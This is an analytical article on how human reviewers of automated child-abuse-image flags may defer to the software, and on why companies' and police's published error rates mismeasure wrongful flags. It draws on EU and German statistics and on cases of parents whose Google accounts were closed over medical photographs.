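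Participants working alone tended to favour the business, for instance when it offered compensation or threatened a penalty. The suggestions weakened most of these biases, but strengthened one and introduced another. Machine advice can therefore both reduce a reviewer's biases and add to them. However, the researchers deliberately wrote good suggestions, so the experiment didn't test whether participants would catch a bad one.

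Li and colleagues also write that moderators over-rely on algorithmic suggestions, which they call the "algorithmic compliance effect". They credit this finding to a 2023 study by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, but the study does not support it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc examined public-sector decisions, not content moderation, and they found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's.

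Lai and colleagues asked 240 Mechanical Turk workers to write rules for when to trust a toxicity model. The workers looked at the model's predictions on comments containing a certain word and decided whether the model handled that word well. The model then acted only on comments that matched their rules, which made its flags more accurate than when it worked alone. Even untrained people can apparently notice where a model fails if they examine many of its decisions together, which a reviewer who sees one flag at a time can't do.

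Research on other kinds of judgement suggests that the details shown beside a machine's answer affect how well people catch its mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters assessed sentences with a model's help. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its judgement with its evidence and reasoning did worse than raters without help, and so did those who saw its judgement with its confidence. Showing the judgement alone had no statistically significant effect. Showing a severity score and a reason with a wrongful flag may therefore mislead reviewers more than showing the flag alone.

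A machine's wrong answer doesn't always make people less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested 122 items on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. The paper calls this overreliance because participants adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not. But on average they did no worse than people who had seen no answer, so many might have made mistakes on these items anyway.

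Deference can be far stronger where a decision leaves a lot of room for judgement. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a hiring experiment in which people showed little bias without recommendations, but followed a severely biased simulated AI's picks about 90% of the time.

None of these experiments involved professional moderators working through a real queue. The two Dutch police reviewers come closest, but they saw colleagues' votes rather than a machine's flag.

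### When nearly every flag is correct

The mix of items in the queue can influence a reviewer even if no label appears on the screen. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for a knife in a scanned bag, call this the prevalence effect. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and they more often report a target that isn't there when nearly every item contains one.

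Signal detection theory explains why. Suppose a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and a share $p$ of the queue is illegal. The best bar for confirming a picture is:

$$c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

As $p$ rises, the bar falls, because most doubtful pictures in such a queue really are illegal. For a reviewer with $d' = 3$, the same skill as in the earlier examples, this gives:

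| Share of flags that are correct | Chance that an innocent picture is confirmed | Innocent pictures confirmed per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 12 |
| 50% | 6.7% | 33 |
| 90% | 22% | 22 |
| 99% | 51% | 5 |

As the machine improves, human review becomes less useful to the innocent users who are still flagged. A machine that is right 99% of the time flags few innocent people, so few of them end up in a report. But reviewers clear only about half of the innocent people it flags, compared with nearly 99% in a queue where most flags are wrong.

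Real reviewers don't calculate a bar, and they may adjust theirs by more or less than the formula implies. Fysh and Bindemann's students behaved roughly as the formula predicts after feedback showed them that nearly all the pairs matched. Hiding individual flags won't remove this effect if reviewers know that the queue contains only flagged items.

A long run of correct flags can also make reviewers trust the machine more, which is a separate cause of wrongful confirmations. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were consistently very accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Beck's participants didn't become more trusting after three correct suggestions, but three may be too few, and they soon saw many wrong ones. In a queue made up entirely of flags, the share of illegal pictures equals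 the machine's success rate, so an experiment would need to vary the two separately to find out which affects reviewers more.

### Speed, distress and quality checks

Moderators often work under conditions that these experiments did not reproduce. Beck's participants averaged 48 seconds per table after the first three, and they had only ten to check. The Dutch police reviewer who mentioned reviewing 120,000 images in a day had a fraction of a second for each.

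Evidence on whether time pressure makes people defer more is mixed, and none of it comes from reviewers of content matches. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time. In the face-matching study on time pressure, participants who had to hurry did not accept more of the system's errors. In Beck's own experiment, time spent barely correlated with accuracy before adjustment for other differences. After adjustment, slower participants caught more wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones.

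Li and colleagues cite research showing that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement. That would make a reviewer worse at telling innocent pictures from illegal ones, but it doesn't establish that the extra mistakes come from accepting the machine's flag. Ziadeh and Knoche argue more specifically that tiring visual work leads people to look only at what the machine has highlighted.

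Distress may make reviewers more likely to defer to the flag, but this is an inference. Lai and colleagues cite research on the emotional strain volunteer moderators experience, and the Dutch interviewees described a similar burden. A reviewer who wants to stop looking may decide after a brief glance at a blurred picture. The reviewer then has less evidence from the picture and relies more on the flag.

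Quality checks could have a similar effect. Companies commonly set accuracy targets for moderators, and may measure accuracy by how often an auditor agrees with them. Suppose a reviewer thinks a photograph of a toddler in a paddling pool is innocent, but expects a 70% chance that an auditor who can see the flag will confirm it. Clearing the picture would then probably count as an error even if the reviewer is right, so a reviewer whose job depends on the accuracy score has a good reason to confirm the flag.

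The Dutch reviewer's remark about defending verdicts in court suggests that having to answer for a decision can also help innocent users. None of the experiments described here randomly varied whether reviewers had to answer to an auditor, a judge or nobody, so the effect of accountability on wrongful confirmations remains unmeasured.

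## How often are flags wrong, and how is that measured?

In 2024, Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its software had flagged as CSAM on messaging and email services in the European Union, an error rate of 0.54%. Yubo, a French social app for young people, reported 13%. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the companies were looking for different things and used different formulas.

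Both figures appear in the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), which reviews a temporary rule that let such services scan messages voluntarily. None of the five companies that sent data used the Commission's standard form, which they said had come out too late.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flagged items that reviewers did not confirm, out of all flagged items |
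| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after an appeal, out of all items Meta acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account restrictions reversed, out of all appeals against them |
| Microsoft | None | None | Too little data to calculate a rate |

(Grooming means approaching a child for sexual purposes.) LinkedIn's 0% is zero divided by zero, which isn't a rate. Microsoft mentioned reversed decisions on 34 items and rightly didn't turn them into a percentage.

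Google's and Yubo's figures consist entirely of reviewers' decisions, and Meta's figure depends on who appeals. The Commission writes that these statistics leave out human review and reflect only the accuracy of the technology, which can't be right for these three companies.

The table also contains little that applies to the parent whose phone backed up the paddling-pool photograph. The EU rule covered messages, not photo storage, and Google's figure covers only hash matching, not the classifiers that might flag such a picture. Yubo's figure includes new images, but the company didn't separate them from grooming.

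### When the reviewer is the yardstick

Google told the Commission that it had identified 1,824 items of CSAM in 2024, which is the number of flags minus the 10 that reviewers rejected. The error rate counts only those 10 as mistakes, so if a reviewer wrongly confirmed a family photograph, it is among the 1,824 and counts as a correct flag.

An invented example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose software flags 1,000 items, of which 900 are illegal and 100 are innocent, so the true error rate is 10%. The three reviewers from the earlier signal detection example would produce very different figures for the same software:

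| Reviewer | Innocent items rejected, of 100 | Illegal items rejected, of 900 | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High bar | 98 | 155 | 25.3% |
| Low bar | 80 | 14 | 9.4% |
| Always agrees | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The company whose reviewers agree with everything gets a perfect score and reports all 100 innocent people. The company whose reviewers protect innocent users best looks worst, partly because they also reject many illegal items. In general, if $e$ is the true share of flags that are wrong, $w$ the share of innocent flagged items that reviewers confirm, and $m$ the share of illegal ones that they reject, the published rate $r$ is:

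$$r = e(1-w) + (1-e)m$$

Priming makes reviewers more likely to confirm a flag, which raises $w$ and lowers $m$, and both changes reduce $r$. If a company stopped showing its reviewers the flag, its published error rate might rise even though the software hadn't changed and fewer innocent people were being reported.

Google's low published error rate could come from a good human check or a rather poor one. Suppose 1% of its 1,834 flags, or about 18, were wrong, and its reviewers behaved like the mistake-minimising reviewer described earlier, who confirms about half of the innocent pictures in such a queue. They would reject about 9 innocent items and 2 illegal ones, and wrongly confirm the other 9 innocent items. Counting the 11 rejections as errors, Google would publish a rate of 0.6%, very close to the one it actually published. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published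 figure doesn't rule it out.

Reviewers may not have looked at every item either. The Commission lists "systematic" human review at Google in 2023 only for possible new material. It says that reviewers "audited" hash matches, which could mean they checked a sample. According to court testimony in the Brillhart case, Google also sent known matches to NCMEC without reviewing them again. If reviewers had checked a tenth of the 2024 flags and rejected 10, the error rate among checked items would be about 5.5%, ten times the published rate.

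An error rate per item can also understate the risk per person, because an offender may send many illegal files while a wrongly flagged parent may have sent only one. Google reported 503 accounts in 2024. If the 10 rejected items came from 10 other people, about 2% of the people flagged were innocent even by the reviewers' judgment.

The apparent improvement between 2023 and 2024 is uncertain too. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a change at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

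### When only appeals count

Meta counts an action as a mistake only if the user appeals and Meta agrees. It counts every other action as correct, and in 2023 users appealed only about 7% of actions. Some of those who didn't appeal were no doubt guilty, but an innocent person may be too embarrassed to argue about such an accusation, or may assume a company won't listen.

Suppose Meta is wrong about 1% of the items it acts on, a fifth of the affected users appeal, and half of them win:

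$$1\% \times 20\% \times 50\% = 0.1\%$$

That is roughly the rate Meta reported for 2024, but the true rate in this example is ten times as high. The published rate would also fall if Meta made its appeal form harder to find. A lower figure for 2024 could mean better detection, fewer appeals or stricter appeal reviewers.

The error rate among appeals would instead overstate the rate for everyone, because people with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal. Whoever decides the appeal also knows that Meta has already acted, so this measure is partly circular in the same way as Google's.

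Yubo's 87% "accuracy rate" for detecting grooming is ambiguous in a different way. Yubo counts a flag as correct only if a moderator acts on it. A moderator may take no action because the conversation is harmless, or because it is suspicious but there isn't enough evidence.

### One in 50 billion

Companies and officials also quote much lower error rates, but these are usually false positive rates, which measure the share of innocent items that software flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If illegal items are rare, software can have a very low false positive rate and still have poor precision.

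The Commission confuses precision with the false positive rate when it says that a classifier from Thorn, an American non-profit that builds detection tools, can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision of 99% means that 1% of flags are wrong, and the false positive rate can't be worked out from that alone. If the classifier catches every illegal image, both figures can be true only when about 9% of the images are illegal. That might be the case in a test set, but not in people's messages.

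Microsoft processed 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified about 32,000 as CSAM, according to its data. At that volume, a tool that wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent items would add 11.7 million wrong flags, about 370 for every correct one. Microsoft's count may omit a lot of new material that its tools can't recognise, but even if there were ten times as many illegal items, about 97% of the flags would be wrong.

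For PhotoDNA, the Commission quotes a false positive rate of no more than 1 in 50 billion, from the computer scientist Hany Farid's 2019 testimony to the US Congress. It doesn't say whether the rate is per image or per comparison between an image and a list entry. If it is per comparison, about one innocent image in 4,000 would match something on a list of 12 million entries. The rate is presumably per image, in which case Microsoft's 11.7 billion items a year would produce a chance match about once every four years.

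Critics mix up these measures too. In a 2022 blog post, Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, put the accuracy of detection tools "significantly above 90%". The American digital-rights group EFF responded that scanning billions of messages with "a false positive rate of 'above 90%'" would wrongly flag millions of them. Johansson had claimed the opposite, that the tools were right more than 90% of the time. If she meant precision, the number of wrongful flags has to be calculated from the number of flags, not the number of messages scanned. EFF was right that her figures gave no reason for confidence, since they didn't show how many people the software would flag.

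### LinkedIn's 75 accounts

Results from later in the reporting process look much worse than the companies' error rates. According to EFF, EU authorities received reports about 75 LinkedIn accounts in the second half of 2021 because files in them matched known CSAM. Manual review confirmed CSAM in only 31 cases, or 41%. With so few accounts, the underlying confirmation rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 53%.

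LinkedIn uses PhotoDNA, as EFF points out, and if the tool is anywhere near as accurate as Farid testified, chance matches are a very unlikely explanation for the other 44 cases. LinkedIn processed just over 24 million images from the EU in 2023, and at one error in 50 billion images it would expect a chance match about once every 2,000 years. More likely, the software correctly recognised a listed picture and the reviewer disagreed with whoever had listed it. The two may have judged someone's age differently, as the Dutch police reviewers often did, or applied different legal definitions. The list entry may also have been a mistake.

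These explanations have different consequences for an innocent user. If a reviewer rejects a picture of a 17-year-old as probably adult, the software may have been right and the reviewer wrong. If somebody added a harmless picture to the list, every account that holds it is at risk. EFF gives only the totals, so LinkedIn's 41% isn't an error rate for the software, but it is a warning that a match can be technically correct and still fail a human check.

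EFF also cites a Facebook study of 150 accounts that the company had reported for alleged CSAM. In 75% of them, users had shared the images without malice, for example out of outrage or as a bad joke. The study shows that many reported users were probably not a danger to children, which matters for how police treat them. EFF presents it as evidence that scans are "simply not accurate", but it provides no evidence that the software misread the files, because a real abuse video forwarded in outrage is still a correct match.

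### What German police call "not criminally relevant"

Germany publishes the clearest police figures. *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025) gives the number of reports from NCMEC that were criminally relevant under German law. The interior ministry (BMI), the federal police (BKA) and the government's abuse commissioner (UBSKM) released it jointly.

| Year | Reports from NCMEC | Criminally relevant | Not criminally relevant |
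|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180,287 | 89,336 | 50.4% |
| 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 | 48.3% |

The 2023 count of relevant reports comes from a government answer published by the German parliament (Bundestag, 2025). In it, the government described the share in both years as "slightly more than half", although the 2023 share was slightly less than half. The share has hardly changed since. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reported in June that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC and that roughly half were not criminally relevant.

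According to an infographic from the BKA, staff first decide whether a report is relevant under criminal law, then look for leads that show which local police force is responsible, and finally forward the case. "Not criminally relevant" is therefore a legal judgment about the whole report and doesn't show whether software misidentified an image.

Many reports don't start with a picture. Of the 158,503 reports that France received from NCMEC in 2024, 28,737 concerned financially motivated sexual extortion or the corruption of minors. A report may also describe something that is legal in one country but not in another. If two 17-year-olds exchange a nude picture where the law allows it, software that flags the picture as a sexual image of a minor has classified it correctly, but the police will close the case.

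Some reports would fail a legal test even if no software were involved. Stopline, an Austrian hotline to which people report illegal content, received 40,831 reports of child sexual abuse between January and July 2025. It judged 32,293 of them illegal under Austrian law and the other 21% not illegal. About two-thirds of the reports arrived in February, so one large batch could have shaped the result, and people who report websites differ from software that scans messages. Still, a fifth of reports failing a legal test does not by itself show that the software is faulty.

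The German figure sets a rough upper limit. If the BKA was right about the reports it considered relevant, wrongful flags can explain at most 48% of reports in 2024. They could also explain none, because in principle every irrelevant report could have started with a correct flag. The upper limit depends on the judgment of officers who know that a company and NCMEC have already reported the user. A BKA situation report for 2023 describes NCMEC as checking companies' reports before passing them on, but NCMEC had forwarded nearly all foreign reports automatically in 2022. An officer who assumes that an American analyst has looked at the file may give the report too much credit.

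Other police figures are even less suitable as error rates. In heise online's *Sexual abuse*, BKA president Holger Münch said that his office had forwarded cases from the 2024 reports to state authorities about 16,000 times. That is about 8% of the total, but several reports can concern one suspect, and others may contain no usable lead. Danish police opened 2,097 cases in a year with 10,918 reports. Sweden told the Commission that one police case can combine several reports about the same user, and that not every report describes a crime under Swedish law. Ireland gave a total of 13,334 for 2024 but did not give the share that its police considered criminal.

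Even a correct, criminally relevant flag may not lead to an adult offender. UBSKM's *Zahlen und Fakten Sexualisierte Gewalt gegen Kinder und Jugendliche* (2026) reports 34,819 suspects in German cases involving abuse images of children in 2025. Of these, 15,161 (44%) were children or adolescents, many of whom had filmed themselves.

### How each side reads the numbers

The Commission concludes that reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm flagged material and that a small fraction turns out not to be CSAM. This fairly describes what Google reported, but as evidence about innocent users it is circular, as described above. Yubo's 20% is also hard to call a small fraction. The Commission first finds the data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the scanning is proportionate, and then sees "no indications" that it isn't.

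Patrick Breyer, a former Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, calls this a logical fallacy in *Chat control evaluation report*, and he has a point. He argues that lawmakers who want to suspend a right have to show that doing so is necessary, and that missing data can't show this. He is also right that the Commission couldn't link companies' reports to convictions across the EU.

His treatment of the error rates is weaker. The Commission remarks that the figures leave out human review, and he takes this to mean that the software is even less accurate than they suggest. If the remark were true, the figures would already describe the software alone, and the results after review would be better. He also warns that Yubo's error rate means that thousands of innocent users are flagged, and that the company might wrongly report them to police. If all of Yubo's confirmed cases began as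 automatic flags, its moderators dismissed about 2,600 other flags in two years, so "thousands" is plausible. These users were harmed, because a stranger read their private conversations, but the moderators did not act against them, so the figure doesn't count anyone wrongly reported.

Breyer then puts the "actual error rate" at 50–75%, citing German police and Johansson. The lower end matches the share of reports that the BKA considers legally irrelevant, which is not the same as the share that software got wrong. Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left party member of the Bundestag, also conflates the two when she calls almost half of the reports "Falschmeldungen" (false reports), and Meister uses the word in a heading. Both make a stronger argument when they object that police receive hundreds of private, legal items a day, because that is an intrusion whether a machine or a legal definition caused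 it.

Officials and child-protection bodies tend to stress what would go undetected without the reports. The German government told the Bundestag that a considerable share of solved cases already depends on them. When the EU rule was about to lapse in April 2026, the BKA warned of a "drastic" fall in reports. Meister found only a slight decline afterwards, because several large companies had kept scanning on other legal grounds. The abuse commissioner, Kerstin Claus, feared a "serious investigative gap", according to osna.fm's *Expert Slams Alarming Rise in Child Sexual Exploitation*. Reports can be essential for finding abused children even if half of them are legally irrelevant, so this argument is compatible with the critics' figures, but neither shows how often innocent people are reported.

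### What would give a true error rate

A company would need to find out how often its reviewers are wrong, using pictures whose status it knows from another source. These could be family photographs with a documented history, and pornography whose performers have proved their ages. If the company mixed them into the ordinary queue as though the software had flagged them, it could count how many the reviewers confirmed. That gives $w$. A similar test with established abuse images gives $m$. The company could then correct its published rate:

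$$e = \frac{r - m}{1 - w - m}$$

In the invented example, the low-bar reviewer has $r = 9.4\%$, $w = 20\%$ and $m = 1.6\%$, and the formula recovers the true error rate of 10%. It also gives 10% for the high-bar reviewer. For the reviewer who always agrees, the formula divides zero by zero, because that reviewer's decisions contain no information about the software. The correction works only if the test pictures are as hard to judge as the ones the software flags. Reviewers could score well on obvious holiday snaps and still misjudge harder pictures.

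An outside auditor could also mix a random sample of confirmed items with similar pictures that no software had flagged, and have several experts judge them all without knowing the earlier verdicts. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of mistakes is below 0.1%, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 confirmed items and find no mistakes. Even all 1,824 of Google's confirmed items from 2024 would be too few.

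The results would be much more useful if companies reported exact hashes, perceptual hashes and classifiers separately, stated how many flags a person looked at, and counted people as well as files. Police could help by recording why they closed a report. The BKA already decides whether each report is criminally relevant. If its staff also noted whether the file showed a legal picture of a minor, an adult or an ordinary family scene, or could not be opened, the BKA could count how many of the 99,375 irrelevant reports in 2024 began with an error by an automated system.

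## What happens to an innocent user, and can an appeal undo it?

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes a stay-at-home father in San Francisco, identified only as Mark. One Friday night in February 2021, he saw that his toddler's penis was swollen and sore, and photographed it with his Android phone. A nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment the next morning, so his wife texted some close-ups to her iPhone and uploaded them to the clinic's messaging system. Mark's hand was visible in one of them. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the infection quickly cleared up. The article also describes Cassio, a father in Houston whose trouble with Google began a day after Mark's.

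Mark's phone had backed up the photographs to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them and Google's reviewers decided the photographs broke the rules. Two days after he took the pictures, Google told Mark it had disabled his account over "harmful content" that might be illegal. He had once worked on another company's software for taking down videos flagged by users, so he knew a person often checks such decisions, and he expected that person to clear him. He filled in an appeal form and explained the infection, but a few days later Google refused to restore the account and gave no reason.

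Google had also reported him. Within a week of the photographs, San Francisco police searched his account under a warrant that covered his internet searches, location history, messages, documents, photos and videos. Mark knew nothing about this until a letter arrived in December, ten months after the search. The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* wrongly treats that gap as the length of the investigation. When Mark called the investigator, the case was already closed. The investigator had concluded that "no crime occurred" and had tried to tell him, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked, because Google had provided both. Mark included the police report in another appeal, which Google also refused.

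Cassio had photographed his son's infection because a paediatrician asked him to. His phone backed up the pictures, and he also sent them to his wife through Google's chat service. A Houston detective called him to the station that autumn. Cassio showed the detective his messages with the paediatrician, and the police quickly cleared him. Google still kept his account closed, although he was a paying customer. A support agent later told him that sending the pictures to his wife had broken the chat service's rule against exploiting children.

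The Times reporter Kashmir Hill later told Pixel Envy that neither father ever got his account back (*From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*). One of them recovered some of his data from the copy Google gave the police.

### What Google's reviewers saw

Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, told The New York Times that reviewers had not detected a rash or redness in Mark's photographs. Google told Gizmodo that its team consults paediatricians to help it recognise users who may be seeking medical advice (*Google Flagged Parents' Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse*). TechSpot's *Google refuses to reinstate account after it flagged medical images* adds that paediatricians train the reviewers to look for problems such as rashes, but that Google does not consult medical experts in cases like these.

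Mark had photographed a swelling, which may not be red and could easily be missed by a layperson in a close-up. Parents also send doctors pictures of things that turn out to be nothing. The absence of a rash is therefore weak evidence that a picture has no medical purpose, and a reviewer who relies on it will wrongly confirm some innocent pictures even after looking carefully.

Reviewers also lacked the best evidence of Mark's innocence, which was that his wife had sent the pictures to the clinic from her iPhone, through a system Google doesn't run. The photographs were innocent because of why Mark took them, but they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals, and Hill, who saw them, thought the decision to flag them was understandable.

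Missing context explains Google's first decision better than its refusal of Mark's appeals. His first appeal gave the medical explanation, and his second included the police report. By then, the police had examined everything Google held about him and reached the opposite conclusion. But they were investigating whether he had committed a crime, and Google could still say that the pictures broke its rules. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor, speculated that it was easier for Google to turn such people away than to decide what parents may properly photograph. If she is right, better information about the pictures would not have changed the outcome.

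Lilley gave a second reason for keeping Mark's account closed. When Google searched the rest of his account, it found a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video and could no longer open it. He guessed that he had filmed his wife and son one morning after waking up.

### Did the flag sway the reviewers?

These two cases can't establish whether knowing about the software's flag primed the reviewers to see abuse. Testing that would require showing the photographs to similar reviewers who didn't know software had flagged them. Many of those reviewers might also have confirmed the photographs as abuse material, because a close-up of a child's genitals is about as similar to it as an innocent picture can be. EFF fairly calls the result a failure of Google's human review, but poor guidance or missing context could have caused it without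 any priming.

EFF also points out that Google accused the two fathers within a day of each other, which could be a coincidence or a sign of a fault at that time. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over such material in 2021, or about 740 a day. Even if only one closure in a thousand was a mistake, Google would have made about five mistakes a week, so two on neighbouring days would not be surprising.

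Priming more plausibly explains the decision about the video. Reviewers found the video because Google already suspected Mark, and they judged it after seeing pictures that they or a colleague had called abuse. Someone who has just read that a father makes child abuse images will see an ordinary moment in the family's bedroom differently.

The search itself also makes a second discovery likely. Suppose a suspicious reviewer would object to one in every 1,000 pictures in an innocent family's collection. If the family has 5,000 pictures, the chance that the reviewer finds at least one is:

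$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%$$

Google could learn almost nothing about the family from such a find, yet Lilley cited the video to support the original decision. To judge the strength of such evidence, a company would need to know how often the same search turns up something objectionable in the accounts of parents it has no reason to suspect.

### What people lose

Mark lost more than a decade of emails and contacts, and the photographs and videos of his son's first years. His mobile phone plan was also with Google, so he lost his number. Other websites sent their security codes to that number or to his old email address, which locked him out of those accounts. He considered suing Google, but decided it was probably not worth the $7,000 it might cost.

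Cassio was buying a house when his email stopped working. When he asked his mortgage broker to change his email address, the broker was suspicious until Cassio's estate agent vouched for him. Both fathers asked the Times not to print their surnames, and Mark said he feared for his reputation. Jon Callas of the EFF thought most people in their position would never go public, which would make the known cases a poor guide to the total.

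A police search harms an innocent person even if it clears them, because strangers read years of their private messages. EFF warns that officers who search an account for abuse images may find evidence of an unrelated offence and pursue that instead. Kate Klonick, a law professor, told the Times that a parent could lose custody of a child. A mistaken report can also lead to an arrest, as it did for a Florida man named Lawshe.

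Some losses are financial. Jennifer Watkins, a medical worker in Australia, could not receive messages about her work schedule or read her bank statements after Google locked her out, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. A ban from Meta's services, which include Facebook and Instagram, can close a business. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers there until Meta banned them over alleged fraud (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). The founder of PRAZZLE Arts, a Hamburg platform for artists, said that festivals began to doubt its stability after Meta removed its Instagram page, and that some stopped replying (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Metas Willkür unterworfen*).

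Closing the account also makes it harder for people to defend themselves. A parent may need an old email from the doctor to prove why the picture exists, but that email is in the closed account. Cassio could still show the detective his messages with the paediatrician, but someone who had emailed a doctor only through Gmail might not be able to.

Mistakes can also make the system look more successful than it is. NCMEC told authorities about more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021, and according to the Times this number included both men's sons.

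### Innocent people with forbidden files

An appeal can fail even when the company accepts that the user meant no harm. One of Watkins's seven-year-old twins filmed his own bottom on a dare and uploaded the video to YouTube through her account. Software flagged it within minutes, an employee confirmed the flag, and Google reported it to NCMEC. When Watkins explained this in her appeal, support agents replied that the video broke the rules even if a child had uploaded it without understanding.

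A mother in Colorado had a similar experience in 2022, after her nine-year-old used her old smartphone to post a video of himself dancing naked. It took her weeks to discover what had happened and four months to get the account back, according to *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023), which quotes Hill's reporting.

Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded a well-known collection of AI training images to Google Drive without knowing that it contained real CSAM. More than 250 academic works had cited or used the images. Google suspended his accounts, as 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* recounts. He then reported the collection to child-safety organisations, one of which confirmed the problem and had the collection taken down, but he remained locked out for months.

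The flag on Russo's files was correct, and Google maintained that the flag on Watkins's video was too. A reviewer who asks only whether the file is forbidden should reject both appeals, even in a perfectly blind review. These users needed someone to ask what they had done and whether they deserved to lose everything in their accounts.

In all three cases, Google restored the account only after a reporter asked about it. Watkins's appeals had failed for more than a month, but Google restored her account within a day of the reporter's inquiry. Google said it understood that nobody had uploaded the video maliciously, which she had told it in her first appeal. So Google could reach a different decision without new facts, once somebody with enough authority looked at the case. Press attention doesn't always work, and it failed for Mark and Cassio. These cases are also known only because a reporter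 took them up.

After the first two cases became public, Jasper promised in October 2022 that Google would give users more detailed reasons and accept documents from doctors, other independent professionals or the police. Watkins appealed about a year later. Google told her the reason was child exploitation, which it had not made clear to Mark, but the result was the same. Google now promises that one of its reviewers will look at a second appeal. For a first appeal, it says only that "Google" reviews the account's data.

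Dave Willner, who has worked on safety at several large technology companies, defended some of this caution. He told the Times that paedophiles collect and share pictures that parents took innocently, so these pictures can still do harm. That is a good reason to remove the picture, but a much weaker reason to delete the family's email.

### How often appeals succeed

The European Commission collected complaint figures from companies that voluntarily scan messages in the EU. Google and Yubo counted accounts, while Meta counted pieces of content.

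| Company | Year | Complaints | Decisions reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2023 | 297 | 10 | 3.4% |
| | 2024 | 216 | 19 | 8.8% |
| Meta | 2023 | about 254,500 | about 11,600 | 4.6% |
| | 2024 | about 76,900 | about 1,800 | 2.3% |
| Yubo | 2023 | 1,159 | about 50 | 4.3% |
| | 2024 | 31 | 0 | 0% |

Microsoft had no complaints in either year, and LinkedIn had one. No company knew of a user who had gone to court.

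These rates are low. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the EU reversed about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions of all kinds that users contested internally. Decisions about child abuse material may be more accurate than decisions about, say, insults. Guilty people may also be more likely to appeal when they stand to lose a whole account, which would lower the share of appeals that deserve to succeed. Or appeal reviewers may be more reluctant to reverse a colleague in these cases, because wrongly restoring an abuser's account would be a terrible mistake.

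The figures can't show which of these explanations is right. Google received 216 complaints in 2024 and reinstated 19 accounts. If only 19 complaints came from innocent people and Google recognised them all, the appeal process made no errors. But if 95 came from innocent people and the appeal reviewers, inclined to trust the first decision, restored one in five, Google would also have reinstated 19 accounts, leaving 76 innocent people locked out. A company could find out which happened by sending the same appeals, mixed with some cases where the right answer is known, to a second group of reviewers who don't know the earlier verdict.

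The share of appeals to Google that succeeded more than doubled between the two years. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Google may have become more willing to grant appeals, or it may have made more mistakes that it could easily recognise.

The reinstatements also make Google's published error rate look less reassuring. Google reported 503 accounts in 2024 for sending CSAM. If the 19 reinstated accounts were among them, Google reinstated nearly 4% of the accounts it had reported, whereas its reviewers rejected 0.54% of flagged files at the first look. The first check would have failed to protect the users of those 19 accounts. The comparison is rough, because some appeals may concern accounts closed in 2023, and Google sometimes reinstates a user without conceding that the flag was wrong, as it did with Watkins.

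Yubo's figures give reason to be cautious about relying on complaint counts. It suspended 7,720 accounts in 2023 and identified 4,484 cases in 2024, a fall of about two-fifths, yet complaints fell by 97%. Users' willingness to complain is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. A change in how Yubo counted complaints, or in how easily users could make them, is more likely.

### Meta's account bans

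Complaints about Facebook and Instagram bans became much more common in 2025 and 2026. Many involve bans for alleged child exploitation, but others involve bans for fraud or with no stated reason. Constantin reports that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. The petition is better evidence of anger than of how many bans were mistaken.

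Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her Meta accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only after the New York Times intervened. If the hackers posted something illegal, Meta may have flagged the material correctly and been wrong only about who was responsible.

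A Toronto woman lost an Instagram account that she had used for 16 years, and nobody could tell her which post had caused the ban. *This Toronto woman was kicked off Instagram and she doesn't know why* (Foran, 2026) quotes an email in which the "Meta Pro Team" eventually told her that Meta had "already acknowledged an error" with her account, but that the decision was final, the system had closed all review channels, and nobody could reverse it.

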